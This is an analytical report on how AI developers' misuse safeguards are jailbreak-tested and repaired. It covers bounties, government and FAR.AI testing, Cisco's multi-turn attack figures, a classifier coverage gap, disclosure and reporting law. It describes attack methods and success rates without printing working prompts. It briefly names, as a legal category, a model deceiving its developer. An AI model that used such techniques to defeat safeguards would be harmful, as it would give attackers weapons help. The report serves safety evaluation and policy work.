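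The failure to find a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours therefore depended on who was trying and what tools they had. It is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail, but much weaker evidence about a well-funded group. Government testers had help that such a group would lack, including internal documents and versions of the model without safeguards, so their success does not mean that an outsider could easily do the same. But an outsider may have more time and may learn from what others publish.

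Automation also makes hours a less useful measure of effort, since software can keep searching unattended. The number of attempts may be a better measure. It also matters for detection, because a search that needs thousands of blocked requests gives the developer many chances to notice the account.

Anthropic responded by patching individual weaknesses. After one of the government testers' discoveries, it also restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. In February 2026, Anthropic said it generally runs a dedicated bounty before significant changes to its classifiers to check that the new version resists jailbreaks.

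Even a classifier that nobody can defeat protects only the conversations it screens. During the prototype test, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a much larger gap. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

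Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model and had staff read the 62 high-risk ones that its own teams' work and planned red teaming did not explain. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode still makes it harder to interpret reports that someone has beaten the classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi argues that there is a good chance such a person went around the classifiers without finding a jailbreak.

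Anthropic already checked for uneven coverage. Its February report described regular tests that send identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud companies' platforms, to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on each. Those tests apparently missed the gap, which was still open when the report came out. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as later admitting that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company now thinks it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

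## What do outside tests show, and how do developers compare?

Anthropic's own checks missed the contractor platforms for almost a year, which is a good reason for people outside a company to test its safeguards. Some outside testers work for the developer under a confidentiality agreement, some work for governments, and a few publish comparisons of competing models. Their results can seem to conflict, mostly because the testers define success differently.

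### Paying people to find jailbreaks

OpenAI opened its first biology bug bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same prizes, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. This made the test more realistic, because OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts and could stop a real attacker before they asked all ten questions.

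In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. A shorter list is easier to complete if the questions are equally hard, but OpenAI may have chosen harder ones.

OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme began with GPT-5.6 and will move on to later models. Developers change their models and classifiers often, so results from a contest that ends in June are weak evidence about the system people use in December.

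Anthropic has run a continuous jailbreak bounty since May 2025. Participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader judges the results. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for partial ones. It reported in February 2026 that more than 100 people had taken part in an average month. Participants use a free version of the model that lets the company monitor their attempts and use them for training.

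A bounty's payment rules affect what it can reveal. OpenAI's earlier contests offered the main prize only to the first winner, so others had less reason to continue once someone had won. Anthropic pays for every new universal jailbreak, which gives it a better idea of how many weaknesses remain. OpenAI's July announcement does not include the first-winner limit.

Both programmes attract people who are willing to identify themselves, sign an agreement and report what they find for a known reward. OpenAI also selects its participants, favouring those with experience in red teaming, security or biology. These people are probably more skilled than most attackers, but they may spend less time on the problem than someone seriously planning an attack.

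### What confidentiality agreements keep from the public

OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message, and Anthropic's participants also sign a confidentiality agreement. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak could help an attacker before the developer fixes it. But the public would learn a good deal about the safeguards from knowing how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long it took them, and this information would be of little use to an attacker.

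OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. Anthropic has disclosed more, including that its bounty and other outside testing found jailbreaks. Without such disclosures, outsiders can't tell a system that nobody has broken from one that several people have broken and the company has repaired.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that current arrangements discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Each company has its own reporting channel, judges how serious a finding is, and has an incentive to play it down. Independent researchers may also worry that testing a model breaks its usage policy, because companies' legal protections for people who report ordinary software flaws often exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has personal experience of the problem. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that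 tests models for developers before release, so he knows the system well but has an interest in expanding outside testing.

Some testers have spoken publicly. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, in the summer of 2025 to test a chatbot before its release. One evening, the chatbot explained how to plan a massacre. Other scientists shared conversations with models that were already public. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says the experts still considered a major biological attack unlikely.

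These accounts are valuable because a specialist can judge whether an answer would be useful, which automated graders do poorly. However, a few alarming transcripts do not show how often the same model refused, and a model under test may not yet have all the safeguards it will have after release.

### What government testers found

AISI, the UK government's testing institute, has worked with most frontier developers, including OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Davies counts a jailbreak as universal only if the information it draws out is accurate as well as harmful.

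AISI's testers jailbroke every system they tried. Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than proprietary ones.

The thirtyfold difference between biology and other subjects is good evidence that developers' work on biology safeguards has had an effect. But five hours is a small part of a project that might last months, so a skilled attacker could still spend that long. A novice might need far longer, or never succeed. The figures probably date from the second half of 2025, since Davies described the work on GPT-5 as recent. They may not describe current models well.

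The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part with AISI in the government testing of Anthropic's classifiers described earlier.

### One set of attacks, four developers

These tests mostly examined one developer's system at a time. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) used the same attacks on the main models of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5, from the company now called SpaceXAI.

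The team prepared 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from publicly known methods. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red teamer assembled the other 500. The team then tested each candidate on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

Running every candidate on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests in each domain. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and it had to work on half of them. They then tried candidates that passed both stages on all 72 of the domain's requests. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54) in any one domain.

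The automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained at least half of the harmful elements on a list made from an unrestricted model's answers.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Biology, random candidates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 0 |
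| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The red teamer's experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the candidates to any particular model, so a more focused effort would probably have found more.

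The same experience made no difference on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues had also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about two weeks earlier and found no universal jailbreaks for either, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's results were consistent across two models each. All of these companies may have changed their safeguards since, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models.

The reasoning settings used in the tests make the gap between developers more convincing. Models generally become harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. The researchers ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings but used only a medium setting for the first tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which should have made those two easier to break.

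### What the prices mean

FAR.AI's most widely quoted figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the amount spent on testing the model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The averages imply that the random search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but must also confirm that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that includes the cost of that check and accounts for many of the successful candidates being near copies of each other. By this estimate, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in each domain except biology, and one for Gemini cost between $307 and $581. Individual figures depend a good deal on the method. For Grok in cybersecurity, the launch announcement gave a cost of $24,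 while the second method gives $206.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could calculate only a minimum cost. They estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak with their kind of search, if it is possible at all, would cost more than about $14,200. This minimum depends partly on how much they tested, and would have been higher if they had tried more candidates and still found nothing.

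These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software or something like it, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because it did not change when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the prices.

### Biology was different

The headline totals are not very informative about biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 minimum in biology as the other two.

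The expert-guided results also show an improvement in biology. Ten of the 500 expert candidates were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many expert-guided jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Gemini's zero in biology comes from random search and doesn't show how Gemini would fare against expert-guided attacks, which found almost 13 times as many jailbreaks on it as random search did across all five domains.

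The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, blurred this distinction. It said that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical results contradict this for biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak for that model. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably but wrongly conclude that reliable help with a biological weapon cost $58.

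The likely reason for the difference is that these companies block biology requests more aggressively than most others. The researchers also sent every request to the models without any jailbreak, and recorded how many the companies' systems stopped before the model produced an answer. For the more technical half of the requests, the shares were:

| Subject of the request | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 |
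|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 19.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |

Google apparently had a strong filter for biology and almost nothing comparable for the other four subjects. SpaceXAI's filtering was similar, but it blocked somewhat more in chemistry. These figures exclude refusals by the models themselves, which stopped nearly all the remaining direct requests. When each of the 72 biology requests was tried ten times, Grok 4.5 answered one of them and the other models answered none.

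OpenAI's figures suggest that this kind of blocking is not the whole explanation. Its system blocked very few direct chemistry requests, yet no candidate jailbreak was universal in chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's own training or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

### A grader that missed a third of the successes

The grading may also have made biology look safer than it was. Members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 responses and compared their judgements with the automated grader's. The grader rarely counted a failure as a success, but it missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed 20 of 60 (33%) in biology, compared with 5 of 44 (11%) in cybersecurity.

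Grading errors matter because a jailbreak had to succeed on 54 of 72 requests to count as universal. If a jailbreak worked on all 72 biology requests but the grader missed a third of the successes at random, it would score about 48 on average and have less than a one in ten chance of counting as universal. In cybersecurity, a perfect jailbreak would score about 64 and pass easily.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem. The grader's mistakes are unlikely to be random, and the 33% comes from only 60 responses. Jailbreaks could reach the required level in biology, as ten did on Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the missed successes do not change the ranking of the models, which seems right because the error rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. But the errors do affect comparisons between subjects and may explain some of biology's apparent advantage.

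The researchers also did not check whether the answers were accurate. They cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks only slightly reduce the performance of the most capable models, and argue that any loss would be too small to change the comparison. That argument is reasonable for a ranking, but it does not establish how much a novice would gain from the answers.

### How much can zero successes show?

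If none of 1,000 randomly chosen candidates works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The Wilson method, which FAR.AI uses for its error margins, gives a slightly higher limit of 0.38%.

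The methods in the study can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the random sample was representative, as many as 300,000 of those combinations (0.3%) could work and the researchers could still have found none. At that rate, someone able to test several thousand combinations would have a good chance of finding one that works, unless the developer noticed the search first.

The calculation does not apply to the expert's 500 candidates, because the expert did not choose them at random. The candidates failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that one skilled person's knowledge of what usually works did not help against those models.

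The study's candidate attacks were also fixed in advance, apart from scripted follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues excluded slower, adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with AISI having broken every system it tested.

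FAR.AI's results are also compatible with reports of individual jailbreaks. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, reports that a researcher jailbroke Fable 5 within two days of its launch on 9 June 2026 and obtained help with explosives and dangerous chemistry. It also describes a bypass of Claude Opus 4.6's biology safeguards. A jailbreak that works on a few requests falls far short of the 54 that FAR.AI required, and Anthropic had about a month to change Fable 5's safeguards before FAR.AI tested it.

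### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the comparison to propose, as a minimum standard, that no frontier model should reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to jailbreaks that are already known or easy to discover. The researchers chose this standard because several developers already meet it with methods they have described publicly.

Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has weaknesses that competitors have already shown how to prevent. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test. Developers may also learn to block the tested attacks without improving their defenses much overall, as can happen with any public test. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change.

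Its recommendations largely match what the strongest developers already do. Companies should screen requests and answers separately, and monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations for signs that it is about to give harmful help. They should also train models to follow the developer's safety instructions even when a user tries to override them, and test combinations of attacks, since a defence that stops each attack alone may fail when an attacker uses several together.

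Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes him as pessimistic about such defences until recently. He is now relatively optimistic that careful developers can contain the worst misuse, partly because of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models perform against weapons-related attacks.

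His optimism depends on developers being careful, but an attacker can look for a developer that isn't. *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI analysis, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A test that used only direct requests would therefore have given it a perfect score, but the testers' attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology and chemistry.

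Mindgard, a security testing company, reported similar problems with two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It persuaded them to explain how to make biological weapons, according to the BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026). Moonshot began an internal review and told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The report gives no success rate, so the result can't be compared with FAR.AI's, but it shows that the models' safeguards could fail in biology.

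### Cisco's figures and what they measured

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It compared 2,006 single prompts per model with 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model. Cisco published the study in May 2026, and it became prominent in July through news reports about biological weapons, although it was mostly about subjects other than biological weapons.

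| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These results are a strong argument against judging a model by single messages alone. GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 in the single-message test but failed more than twice as often in conversations. Turning on reasoning in Grok roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations, and a customer might not know that the setting affects safety.

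Attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded much less often in conversations than in single attempts, even though someone who can try several times should do at least as well as someone who can try only once. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the requests or how Cisco counted attempts. These differences may also explain part of the increases for other models.

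The main limitation of these tests for biology is that the prompts covered many kinds of unwanted content. The single-message attacks succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and those successes do not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. In the conversation tests, Cisco typically made only five attacks on each model in each content category, which is too few to rank the developers on biology. One extra success would change a model's score in a category by 20 percentage points.

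Cisco counted an attack as successful if its evaluation system rated the attacker's objective as achieved. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were likely to work, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users get harmful answers. It also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product.

Cisco sells security tools for AI systems, so it benefits if customers think built-in safeguards are inadequate. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reports that the company used its own AI Defense product for an earlier study of open-weight models, in which attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as those in a single message. Cisco's commercial interest does not make its measurements wrong, and AISI, which sells nothing, also found that every system it tested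 could be broken.

The Next Web's July article *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Chang said no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

The headline paired this finding with a success rate of 88%. That figure matches the result for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning across Cisco's general tests, but Grok was not among the three chatbots in the biology demonstration. The demonstration shows that the safeguards on three leading chatbots can fail, but not how often they fail or whether the information they gave went beyond what a library could provide.

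### How the bar changes the headline

A jailbreak's measured success depends heavily on how success is defined. Suppose a jailbreak has a 70% chance of working on any question, independently of the others, and a tester tries it once on each.

| Definition of success | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers at least one of five questions | 99.8% chance of passing |
| Average success rate | 70% |
| Answers at least 54 of 72 questions, FAR.AI's final stage | about 21% chance of passing |
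| Answers all five questions, as in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | 17% chance of passing |
| Answers all ten questions, as in OpenAI's 2025 bounties | 3% chance of passing |

Two testers could use the same prompt, and one could report that the model was easy to jailbreak while the other reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Small differences also matter near a threshold. If the jailbreak's chance of working on each question rose from 70% to 80%, it would pass FAR.AI's final stage about 89% of the time. In a real bounty, participants can also revise a prompt and try again, so they are more likely to win eventually than these figures suggest.

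The best definition depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's definition and the bounties' are more relevant to novices, who need a jailbreak that works broadly. For a trained scientist, even a low average success rate could be too high. The accuracy of the answers matters for both, but most of these tests measure only whether an answer is detailed and relevant.

Rankings of developers also depend on which of their models a tester includes. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, a regularly updated list based on jailbreaks that outside researchers have confirmed, ranked Grok as the most vulnerable model family in September 2026, followed by Google's Flash, Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet, and then OpenAI's GPT. The list is not specific to biology, and Haiku and Sonnet are Anthropic's smaller models. Haiku 4.5 still had only the company's baseline protections in February 2026. Anthropic therefore looks weaker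 than OpenAI on this list, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's main model. An attacker could choose a less protected model from the same company, but would usually get less capable help from it.

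## What happens after a jailbreak is found?

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives an address where any user can report one, alongside bounty programmes for people who look for weaknesses in its classifiers. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards with what it learned from investigating misuse operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). Investigators need a record of what the user and the model wrote, so Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, a policy it says hurts its relationship with customers.

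Someone who finds a jailbreak could sell it instead of reporting it for a bounty. Anthropic argues in its February 2026 risk report that such a sale would be hard to keep quiet, because any buyer could report the jailbreak and claim the bounty. If each of ten buyers independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The argument fails if jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty, so Anthropic watches black markets for signs of this.

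### From report to repair

When a report arrives, the company has to reproduce the jailbreak, check whether the answers are really harmful, and decide how urgent the problem is. Anthropic says its choice of response, and how quickly it acts, depend on several factors, including these four:

- whether the jailbreak is widely known
- how universal it is, and how much of the model's ability it preserves
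- the resources that each possible response would need
- the effect on legitimate users

A jailbreak that is public, broad and leaves the model fully capable is dangerous for as long as it works, which justifies an expensive or disruptive fix. Developers can take more time to fix a narrow one carefully if only the person who reported it knows about it. Anthropic doesn't say how it weighs the factors against one another, and its list includes no deadlines.

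Anthropic has gone into more detail for cybersecurity, with a draft severity scale that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. Assessors can raise the final rating, for instance when the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

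OpenAI and Google appear to have published less about how they decide to respond to a jailbreak. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats jailbreaks found through monitoring and bounties as evidence of how well its safeguards work, but does not list the factors that determine how they are fixed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lists fixing jailbreaks as one possible measure. Google excluded jailbreaks from the bug bounty it launched for its AI products in October 2025, and asked people to report harmful content through the products' feedback tools.

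As a temporary fix, the developer might make a classifier more cautious about anything resembling the reported jailbreak, and accept that it will block more harmless requests for a while. A lasting fix usually requires retraining the classifier or the model on many variations of the attack, along with harmless requests that look similar. The developer then has to test whether the original jailbreak still works, whether altered versions do, and whether ordinary users can still get answers.

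How long fixing a jailbreak takes matters because a biological weapons project would probably last for months. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 37 to 73 days a year. In February 2026, it reported that it had seen no such jailbreaks in more than six months. But the jailbreaks it learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. It did not say how long the fixes took.

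The prediction also leaves out how the days are distributed. If they were scattered, an attacker who needs regular help would keep being interrupted, but the same number of days in a row might be enough to finish a difficult stage. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, though it considers this less likely to succeed.

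### Repairing the wider weakness

Fixing one jailbreak can leave similar ones working. If a classifier has learned to recognise only the reported version, a small change may get past it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to perform poorly in their tests, because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. They wrote new versions instead, because they thought the weakness behind an attack often remains after the patch.

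Shared weaknesses can also help the developer, since one repair may stop several jailbreaks. Anthropic says many of the universal jailbreaks it knows of exploit overlapping weaknesses, so repairing them may also stop some that nobody has reported. The results from FAR.AI are consistent with this. Across five subjects on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where expert-guided attacks did better, random ones usually did too, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise had made attacks on existing weak points more effective but had not uncovered different ones.

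However, a fix in one subject may not carry over to another. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology but not in FAR.AI's other four subjects, so whatever changed did not fix a general weakness.

Developers can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain by comparing what independent testers find. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it found about 40% of all the weaknesses, so the total would be about 20. Together the teams have found 14 distinct weaknesses, which leaves about six. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

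Some weaknesses require a design change. Anthropic made one such change when it introduced an exchange classifier, which reads requests and answers together. The company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this made its system better at recognising jailbreak attempts.

Automated testing can speed up the search for related weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with people who worked on bounties from April to September 2026. Both attacked three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions. The system's result was better than the best human submission for 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied with it for the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

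This makes it realistic to attack a repair thoroughly before relying on it. The update does not report how many universal jailbreaks the system found, and success on individual questions does not show that one method works on all eight. The speed of the search is also a concern for the classifiers, because an attacker who built a similar system could search just as quickly, though only from accounts that Anthropic can monitor and close.

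### What should become public?

Customers, scientists and governments need evidence that a company finds and repairs jailbreaks, but a working example would also help attackers. The standard compromise in software security is for the finder to tell the responsible company privately, then publish the flaw after a fixed period. Anthropic shortened this period in November 2026 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, in response to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

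The case for publishing a biology jailbreak is weaker than the case for publishing a software flaw. The argument for publishing software flaws is that defenders gain more than attackers do, because everyone who runs the software can install a repair or take other precautions. But only Anthropic can repair Claude's safeguards. Timm and colleagues also found that some techniques work across several companies' models, so publishing a jailbreak after one company has fixed it could expose the others. Warning the other developers privately would make more sense.

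A deadline does put pressure on a slow company, and without one an embarrassing jailbreak could go unfixed indefinitely. Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. If automated systems can find strong attacks within two days, someone else may soon rediscover a jailbreak that its finder kept secret.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full points if it is public. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, but it means the same failure can receive a lower rating because its finder kept it confidential. A low rating therefore does not necessarily mean that the safeguard failure was minor.

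Most of the evidence that outsiders need is safe to publish. FAR.AI published its success rates, costs and grading errors, along with two shortened conversations that left out the jailbreaks. It sent the full transcripts privately to the companies concerned. Readers could compare the developers and find the problems with the biology grading without seeing a working attack on a biology safeguard.

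Companies could similarly publish when they received a report of a jailbreak, how broad it was, when they fixed it and who tested the fix. Anthropic's February report doesn't give this history for individual jailbreaks. It says that most jailbreaks seem to weaken the model, sometimes substantially, but withholds some supporting detail for public safety. Zhu and colleagues measured only small losses in Opus 4.6, so an independent reviewer with access to the withheld material should check Anthropic's claim.

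### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak. The case concerned cybersecurity rather than biology, but it is a rare public record of how a disputed jailbreak was handled, from the first report to the fix.

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June, the government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

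Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

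If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new and would rate at or near the bottom of Anthropic's draft scale. But a harmless answer can still reveal a serious gap in the safeguards, and the government may have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for judging how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

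Anthropic took about two weeks to make the repair, training a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

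A 99% block rate alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 99 blocked requests would give the company a good chance of noticing the account.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 was still limited to selected US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide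 after a two-week government ban*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A similar dispute about biology would probably be harder to resolve. Anthropic could give other models the same software and see whether they found the same vulnerabilities, but nobody can safely follow a model's instructions for a biological weapon to see whether they work. The parties would have to rely on expert judgement and safer substitute tasks. Anthropic's draft scale does not cover biology.

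After the episode, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Which failures must a company report?

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but they mostly define those incidents by harm that has already happened.

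| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, certain deaths or injuries, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
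| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies following the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm |

California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. One of these is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An attack of that kind would clearly require a report, but a universal jailbreak that a researcher found and the company fixed would not, because no harm resulted.

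The law's other categories do not cover these jailbreaks either. One applies only if someone is hurt and concerns access to the model's weights, which a jailbreak does not involve. Another covers a model that deceives its own developer, but in a jailbreak the user defeats the safeguards. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its risk reports and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, so it may not have to report a jailbreak it treats as serious.

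New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025. It included critical failures of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a universal biology jailbreak might well have qualified. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

The EU's definition includes harm that a model causes indirectly, which could cover an attack in which the model's advice was only one contribution, but it still requires harm. If nobody was hurt, a company would probably have no duty under any of the three sets of rules to report even a long failure like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

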